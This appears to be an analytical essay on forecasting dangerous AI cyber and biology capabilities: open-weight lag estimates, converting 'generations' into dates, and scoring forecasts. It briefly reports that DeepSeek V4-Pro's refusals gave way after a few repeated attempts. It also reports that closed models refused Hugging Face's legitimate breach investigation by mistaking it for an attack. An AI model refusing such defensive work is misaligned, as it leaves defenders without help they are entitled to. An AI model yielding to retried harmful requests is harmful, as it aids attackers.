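Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. *Claude Mythos #2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying it had used the model over the past few weeks to find thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic then gave access to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

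Withholding a model delays access to its capabilities only briefly if a competitor is close behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute has seen. Mythos Preview was still clearly better at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 57.2 to GPT-5.5's 40.7 on the ExploitBench benchmark.

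GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can be public while some of its abilities are not. The version on general sale refuses most forbidden cyber requests, and OpenAI keeps the strongest cyber functions for approved customers of a programme called Daybreak. It did the same with GPT-5.6 in July, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, again only for selected Daybreak customers. Astra's release in September could therefore count as confirming a prediction that "the next generation" would bring dangerous cyber skills, but not a prediction that the public would have them.

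Restricted access can also fail. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, says that unauthorised people got into Mythos. If so, they had unguarded access before any public release.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best-known estimate of the open-weight lag comes from Epoch AI, which puts it at an average of four months for the start of 2026. The calculation has four steps:

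1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI picks the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. It recalculates the ECI many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, which shows how far each model's score could be off.
3. It looks for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that open-weight model. "Not clearly better" means that the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the resamples.
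4. It counts the days since that date, and averages the counts over the whole period.

Four months is better treated as the low end of the lag, because the 5% rule counts an open-weight model as having caught up even when it is probably worse. If Epoch AI requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Open-weight models were also 8 ECI points behind on average, and the frontier takes six to seven months to gain that much at its recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year.

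Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a simpler method and a different index, from Artificial Analysis. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a public closed model reached it. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

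The lag between closed and open-weight models grows each day until the next strong open-weight release, so measuring it only on release days underestimates it. If a new open-weight model comes out every three months and always matches the frontier of three months earlier, a closed model that just misses being matched by one release won't be matched until the next, almost six months after it came out. The average wait is four and a half months. Epoch AI's daily average accounts for this.

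For cyber, the lag appears to be longer. AISI measures it by finding a closed model that did about as well on its tests and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on narrow cyber tasks. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. But on the 32-step network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months is therefore too short for DeepSeek on long operations.

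The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate in the same range, 5.7 months, from Lyptus Research. In October, Epoch AI compared models on a cyber version of its index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

| Estimate | Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
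| Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cyber tests | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber time horizon | Up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
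| Epoch AI | Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI warns that its result does not cover other capabilities, and Kimi K3 shows why. On Raschka's general measure, it was only 95 days behind at launch. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading US models when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on developing attacks. The article suggests that the reason may be distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. That would make sense if the stronger model refuses cyber requests, because its output would then contain little to copy.

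None of these estimates covers biology. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) was written just after the release of Claude Opus 4 by a former leader of OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities. Adler argued that other developers would match Opus 4 within months, as DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after its preview. He was right about general ability, since within 64 days an open-weight Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba had a higher ECI than Opus 4. But that doesn't show that Qwen3 could give the same help with a biological weapon, so applying the general lag to biology is a guess.

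### When the real gap is wider

Developers can tune their models for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions nobody outside has seen. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may not be real, because private testers often use outside hosting companies, some of which may run the models badly.

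The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the kind of work. On Epoch AI's office tasks in October, the closed models did best on well-defined work such as programming, but the open-weight models struggled even with that. A model that matches last spring's leading model on an index may be further behind on a job with many steps, as GLM-5.2 was on AISI's networks.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier has just jumped. In mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind on cyber, but CAISI judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in those months. AISI said the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index, but it was still 5 points below Mythos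 Preview and 11 below the new leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

A user can close some of the gap by spending more. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found for the period since 2024. If an open-weight model gained as much, a fivefold budget would more than make up for its lag. But it may gain less. With a budget of 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step network and then stalled.

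### The falling cost of a fixed capability

How much a user can spend depends on the price, and the price of a given ability drops quickly. AISI compared what models cost on cyber tasks that both of them always solved:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Months later | Price fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 | 2.5 |
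| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 | 45 |

These are advertised prices, which may not equal the cost of the computing, and the two factors are too far apart to give a trend. Still, a test by the company Vals in November suggests the same thing. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a report in Wired, says that a DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals on two simulated company networks for $2 to $3 an attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model met 81% for $17 to $46. The gap was larger on the harder network, where the DeepSeek model met 21 of the 31 goals and the OpenAI model met 27.

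A full run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A determined attacker could afford a single attempt with either model, but $1,000 buys 840 runs with DeepSeek and only 11 with Claude. Defenders get the same discount when they search their own software for vulnerabilities.

Hardware is also becoming less of a barrier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*). Anyone who wants to run a model at home, where no hosting company can see how it is used, may therefore have to wait longer than the four months a large open-weight model takes to appear, but probably less than a whole numbered generation.

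Training costs fall more slowly than these prices. At the rates of improvement Epoch AI estimates for algorithms and hardware, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of about 4 a year, so a tenfold drop takes about 20 months. At that pace, Schmidt's $100 million threshold could not have lasted long.

### Is the lag time to prepare?

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic gave selected companies Mythos Preview for the same reason, and expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

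Some defenders have used the time. Mediafax describes a study of 13 large companies that received Mythos Preview. The number of software flaws they disclosed rose by about 120% relative to 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not get it. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, a fairer comparison group, the increase was about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so even the smaller figure may partly reflect that selection.

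But defenders can use only part of the lag, because they have to wait for access and users take time to install fixes. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind and a fix takes two months to reach users. A company with access from the first day has four months to find flaws that can still be fixed in time. If it waits three months for access, it has one month. Publishing a fix can also help attackers before users install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

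Critics reply that danger does not follow immediately when an open-weight model catches up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalled arguing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. By 30 October he was less sure. A wave of serious flaws had come to light that month, and he now expected an expensive period of adjustment, though he still stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

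GLM-5.3 is not quite the test Lambert wanted, because it remained below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index and a month is a short time to judge by. The October disclosures don't prove him wrong either, because more disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are working harder.

The length of the extra delay depends on its cause. Safeguards on a closed model protect that model for as long as they hold, and they let the company ban people who misuse it. They can't delay the release of an equally capable open-weight model, except perhaps by making the closed model harder to copy. Once a model's weights are public, safeguards add almost no delay. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. Cost adds little further delay because it falls so fast.

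The need for skill and materials is a better reason to expect a delay, and it applies mostly to biology. Adler, who worried about wide access more than most, granted that laboratory materials might be a bigger bottleneck than people believed. The beginners in the laboratory trial got no significant benefit from frontier models with the filters off, so wide access to similar models would probably not have made those beginners dangerous. A cyber attacker using a model needs no laboratory. The open-weight lag is therefore a reasonable estimate of the time left in cyber, but only a minimum in biology.

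Wide access also helps defenders whom the closed programmes leave out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that closed models had refused to help because their safeguards mistook the investigation for an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that month that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos responds that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for companies such as Hugging Face.

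### Wide access before the next generation

OpenAI's last whole-number step took 13 months, and the open-weight lag is shorter than that on every estimate above. Even doubling Epoch AI's four to six months to allow for private benchmarks gives 8 to 12 months. So if a capability first reaches the public with one numbered generation, an open-weight model will probably have it before the next one arrives.

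Open-weight models have twice caught up with one generation of OpenAI's models before the next arrived. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI took 29 months to replace GPT-4 with GPT-5. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 then passed GPT-5 on the ECI in April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5's release and four and a half months before GPT-6. That lag is twice Epoch AI's average, partly because it runs until an open model scored higher than GPT-5, rather than until one came within the margin of error.

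If a turn takes 13 months, open-weight models that lag by four to seven months are between a third and a half of a turn behind. Someone who expects a dangerous cyber capability in "one more turn" should expect it in a public release after about 13 months and in an open-weight model after 17 to 20. The company's own staff would have the model a month or more before the public release. If each decimal release counts as a turn, the lag is longer than a turn, because OpenAI releases a new main model about every eight weeks and would release two or three more before an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

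## Turning a number of turns into dates

A danger that is one or two turns away will usually arrive sooner than one or two full turns after the statement, because the current generation has usually been out for a while and the next may be only weeks away. If a turn takes 18 to 36 months, counting full turns from the date of the statement gives a range of 18 to 72 months, which assumes that a new generation came out that day.

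### The conversion formula

The number of months until a capability arrives is

w + (n − 1) × m + a

where w is the wait for the next generation, n is the number of turns, m is the average interval and a is the access lag. For a forecast about public release, a is zero. Only the turn in progress can be partly over, so the formula treats it separately and counts every later turn as a full interval.

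If a generation has just appeared, w equals m. If every length from 18 to 36 months is equally likely, m is 27 months, so one turn takes 27 months on average and two take 54.

If we don't know how far into the interval the speaker was, the expected wait is slightly longer than half the average interval, or 13.5 months. This is because a given longer interval is more likely to contain a random moment than a given shorter one. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (Masuda and Porter, 2020) gives the example of an hour with six gaps of 4 minutes between buses and three of 12. The long gaps take up 36 of the 60 minutes, so a passenger who arrives at a random time has a 60% chance of landing in one. The average wait is 4 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 20 seconds for half the average gap.

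The same reasoning gives the general formula:

1. Lay many intervals end to end and pick a moment at random. The chance of landing in an interval of length T is T divided by the total length of all the intervals.
2. Within that interval, every moment is equally likely, so the average wait until it ends is T/2.
3. Multiplying the chance by the wait gives T² / (2 × total length).
4. Adding this up over all the intervals gives the sum of the squares divided by twice the sum of the lengths. Dividing the top and bottom by the number of intervals turns both sums into averages.

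The expected wait is therefore

E[T²] / (2E[T])

where E means "the average of". *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) derives it from the same weighted average, and Masuda and Hiraoka (2020), in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922*, get there by working out the whole distribution of waits.

If intervals are spread evenly between 18 and 36 months, their mean, E[T], is 27 and their variance is 18²/12, which is also 27. E[T²] is the mean squared plus the variance, or 729 + 27 = 756, so the expected wait for the next generation is E[T²]/(2E[T]) = 756/54 = 14 months. The generation after that is expected one average interval later, at 41 months.

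The paradox adds only half a month here, because the longest interval is just twice the shortest. It would add much more if releases were completely irregular. Masuda and Hiraoka show that when an event is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was, the average wait equals the average interval, which would be 27 months. OpenAI's record is much closer to the regular case. Its three latest whole-number intervals, of 33, 29 and 13 months, give an expected wait of 14.0 months, compared with 12.5 months if they had been equal.

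If one turn and two turns are equally likely, the mean wait from a random starting date is (14 + 41)/2, or 27.5 months. If a generation had just appeared, the mean wait would be 40.5 months.

If the capability takes one turn, there is a 93% chance that it will arrive within 27.5 months, but if it takes two, the chance is only 9%. So 27.5 months is not the most likely arrival date, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the number of turns matters more than the exact length of each one. There is an 80% chance that the capability will arrive in about 5 to 50 months.

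### Counting from a known release

The 14-month average applies when the reader doesn't know when the last generation came out. Release dates are public, so anyone who knows the date of a statement can make a better estimate. If the last generation is s months old and s is less than 18, the average wait is 27 − s months. Once s passes 18, the interval must be between s and 36 months long, so the average wait is (36 − s)/2. For example, when s is 24, the average wait is 6 months.

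The random start also assumes that people make these statements at a steady rate. They may talk more about the next generation when there are rumours of it, which would make the true average wait shorter than 14 months. Schmidt, for example, gave his podcast interview in the twentieth month of a 29-month interval.

On 3 December 2026, GPT-6 Astra was exactly three months old. Someone who still believed in intervals of 18 to 36 months would have expected the next whole-number generation from OpenAI 24 months later, in December 2028. But OpenAI's latest interval was 13 months. If the next one is the same length, the wait from that day is 10 months, and the generation after that arrives in 23. Here are all the cases together, in months:

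| Interval and starting point | One turn | Two turns | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–36 months, generation just out | 27 | 54 | 40.5 |
| 18–36 months, random start | 14 | 41 | 27.5 |
| 18–36 months, from 3 December 2026 | 24 | 51 | 37.5 |
| 13 months, generation just out | 13 | 26 | 19.5 |
| 13 months, random start | 6.5 | 19.5 | 13 |
| 13 months, from 3 December 2026 | 10 | 23 | 16.5 |

"One or two more turns" can therefore mean an average wait of anywhere from 13 months to more than three years. Most of the difference comes from the interval, and the rest comes from the starting point.

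If turns take 13 months each, the first after GPT-6 Astra would end with a public release in October 2027 and the second with one in November 2028. In cyber, open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind. At that lag, the same capability would be available to anyone between February and May 2028 after one turn, or between March and June 2029 after two. For biology, the lag estimate is only a minimum, so the calculation gives an earliest date but no latest one.

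These dates also depend on the company. Anthropic's latest whole-number interval was also 13 months, but it ended in June 2026, so another of that length would end in July 2027. Google's intervals were 11 months, and its next would end in September 2027. If a forecast counts the next generation from any of the three companies, it would come true with Anthropic's, three months before OpenAI's.

### Counting doublings

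A forecaster who has a steady measure of the capability can leave generations out altogether. The time to reach a threshold is

doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours and the threshold is 128 hours, or a little over three working weeks. The time horizon must double three times to reach the threshold. That takes 12 months if each doubling takes four months, roughly the recent pace, or 21 months if each takes seven, close to the average since 2019.

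This method doesn't require defining a generation or correcting for the starting point, because a measurement taken today already includes any progress since the last big release. It also includes gains from decimal updates.

The 12 months do need a small correction at the other end, because after the trend line passes the threshold, nobody can use the capability until a company releases a model that has it. The same waiting-time formula gives an average wait of 31 days for the six gaps between OpenAI's main releases that ended in 2026, so the 12 months become about 13.

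METR's figures allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and three doublings would make that eight hours. A model should have reached eight hours in February 2026 if each doubling took four months, or in November 2026 if each took seven. Claude Opus 4.5 was still at about five hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in February 2026. The four-month doubling time was right almost to the month, but that is partly hindsight, since METR estimated it from data that include these models. A forecaster in early 2025 who used the long-run doubling time of seven months would have been about nine months late.

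Counting doublings works better than counting turns when the threshold lies on a scale that someone measures regularly. That is seldom true in biology, where the laboratory trial with beginners gives only one data point and therefore no doubling time. The method also fails once models reach the top of the scale, as they have on METR's and AISI's. Even on a good scale, the starting point is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, or 2.1 doublings. At four months per doubling, that uncertainty alone spreads the date over eight and a half months.

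Turns are still the better unit for questions about a product rather than an ability, such as whether a government will have its testing rules ready before GPT-7 is released. They are also the only unit available when all we have is a remark about turns.

### A test from November 2024

Schmidt's remark about "two or three more turns of the crank" is old enough to test the conversion. Sherrer dates the podcast to 14 November 2024. Here is how long each of the three companies then took to release its next two whole-number generations:

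| Company | Next generation | Months | The one after | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 9 | GPT-6 Astra | 22 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 19 |
| Google | Gemini 2 | 1 | Gemini 3 | 12 |

On the plain reading, two turns take at least 36 months. All three companies had finished theirs within 22.

For OpenAI, counting full intervals from the day of the podcast gives 27 months to GPT-5 and 54 to GPT-6. Assuming the podcast fell at a random point in an interval gives 14 and 41. Using GPT-4's release date is better still. GPT-4 was 20 months old at the time, so an interval of up to 36 months had between zero and 16 months left, with an average of 8. That puts GPT-5 in the middle of July 2025, and it came out on 7 August.

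Coming so close with a range 16 months wide was partly luck. The same method puts GPT-6 at 35 months, 13 months too late. This time the error came from the assumed minimum of 18 months between generations, not from the correction for the starting point. GPT-6 followed GPT-5 in less than 18 months, and a forecaster who believed in that minimum would have put the chance of a second generation arriving this soon at only about 2%.

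Applying the 12-to-18-month cycle that Schmidt described to Noema would have led to the opposite mistake. By that cycle, the next whole-number generation after GPT-4 was already two to eight months overdue when he spoke. The cycle was far too short for the interval he was in, though it fitted the next one well.

Schmidt expected two or three turns in five years. If OpenAI keeps taking 13 months per turn, it will complete four by the end of that period in November 2029, and a fifth about three weeks later.

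### Errors to check for

The most common error is to change the definition of a turn partway through the count. For a forecaster who said "two turns" in November 2024 and meant whole version numbers, the second turn came with GPT-6 in September 2026. If the forecaster had started counting decimal releases after GPT-5, the second turn would have been GPT-5.1 in November 2025, almost ten months earlier.

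It is easy to switch between definitions of "generation" without noticing, because companies do it themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* used the word for the step to a new whole number. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that two months later, OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-5.6 because it generally retires models that are "two generations back" once it has rolled out new ones. The new models were GPT-6.2, so GPT-5.6 was one generation back by whole numbers. If every release of the mid-priced Sol model counts, it was three back, and one of those generations lasted only a week, since OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. GPT-5.6 was two generations back only if we count releases of the Astra models, which skipped 6.1.

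A second mistake is to treat a precaution as a finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it was too early to score a forecast of "a Critical model". The system card of 3 September is a proper basis for scoring it, because OpenAI (2026) there calls Astra its first model to reach that level.

News reports can hide the difference between finding that a model reaches a risk threshold and treating it as if it does. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that the two GPT-6.2 models reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. For earlier models, OpenAI had said only that it was treating them as High in biology. A scorer should check the wording in OpenAI's own document before counting both classifications as findings.

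Some forecasters restart the count with each release, saying "one or two more turns" after GPT-5 and again after GPT-6, so the predicted danger always stays the same number of turns away. Forecasters can avoid this by naming the model they count from, preferably in a form that nobody can reinterpret. For example, TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) identifies the version of GPT-5 that developers could request by the name "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which includes its date.

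A forecaster can honestly repeat the same forecast in one case, when each new generation has the same chance of crossing the threshold whatever happened before. If that chance is two-thirds, the average number of turns needed is 1.5, and it is still 1.5 after a generation falls short. But the chance that three generations in a row fall short is 1 in 27, or about 4%, so a forecaster who has repeated the forecast through three failures should doubt the two-thirds estimate.

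Other forecasts can't be proved wrong because their threshold is too vague. A "dangerous cyber model" can be almost anything, so a forecaster can always claim either that it has arrived or that it hasn't. Written conditions help a lot. OpenAI lists two for its Critical threshold, and a model has to meet only one. Even these contain words that need judgement, such as "many" and "hardened". Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold, but also that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. By that account, a prediction that a model would reach Critical has come true, but a prediction of a successful attack on a fully protected target has not.

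A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument. In a test with recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. OpenAI's Astra models would therefore have passed a 50% threshold with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) also gives that date. The increase took 75 days and a decimal update from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. The weakness of such a threshold is that OpenAI runs the test itself and can stop publishing the result.

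Finally, people turn a range into a single date. "One or two turns" becomes "27.5 months", and headline writers then give a month for the danger's arrival, even though the 80% range was 5 to 50 months. The chance of arrival by that month was only about one half, so the forecast has hardly been tested if the danger hasn't appeared by then. An early arrival wouldn't refute it either. A forecaster can keep the range by giving a separate probability for each of several dates.

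### A forecast that someone can score

A forecast that avoids these errors might read:

> By [date], [named organisation] will state in [named type of document] that [a model from a named developer] meets [a threshold, as worded on a given day]. A statement that the organisation cannot rule this out does not count. The probability is [number].

An example forecast, with an invented probability, is "By 31 December 2027, Anthropic will state in a system card that one of its models has crossed CB-2, in the wording of May 2026. A statement that it cannot rule this out does not count. The probability is 30%." The forecast needs to specify the date of the wording because Anthropic has already changed the definition of CB-2 once. It also needs a rule for what happens if Anthropic drops the threshold or stops publishing system cards. The simplest rule is to void the forecast.

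This sentence doesn't mention turns, so the reader can check the result without knowing what a generation is, though the forecaster may well have used turns to arrive at 30%. If the forecast is about wide access, the forecaster should say so and name an open-weight model instead of the developer's own.

Its Brier score is the squared difference between the probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. The 30% forecast would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if Anthropic makes the statement in time, and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecaster with several forecasts averages their scores.

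Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is 70%. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. If they say 100%, it is 0.30, and if they say 50%, they will get 0.25 whatever happens.

We can apply this to November 2024. Take two events: OpenAI releases GPT-5 within 12 months of the podcast, and GPT-6 within 24. Both happened. With intervals of 18 to 36 months, the different ways of counting would have given these probabilities:

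| Method | GPT-5 within 12 months | GPT-6 within 24 months | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full intervals from the day of the podcast | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Random start | 44% | 4% | 0.62 |
| Counting from GPT-4's release | 75% | 6% | 0.47 |
| Saying 50% to everything | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Correcting for the starting point cuts the error by more than half, but the result is still worse than assigning 50% to every event. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from GPT-6, where the assumed interval was too long. Two events are far too few to rank methods in general, especially when they were chosen after the outcome was known, but the scores can still be used to find the mistake.

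The Brier score works poorly for very rare events, including the catastrophes people care about most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the estimated yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3% at the outset and 1.25% if AI helped many non-experts. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.25% scores 0.00016. Both look almost perfect, although one risk is four times the other, and it would take many centuries to tell which forecaster was right. The forecasts worth scoring are those of thresholds, test scores and releases, because they resolve within a few years.
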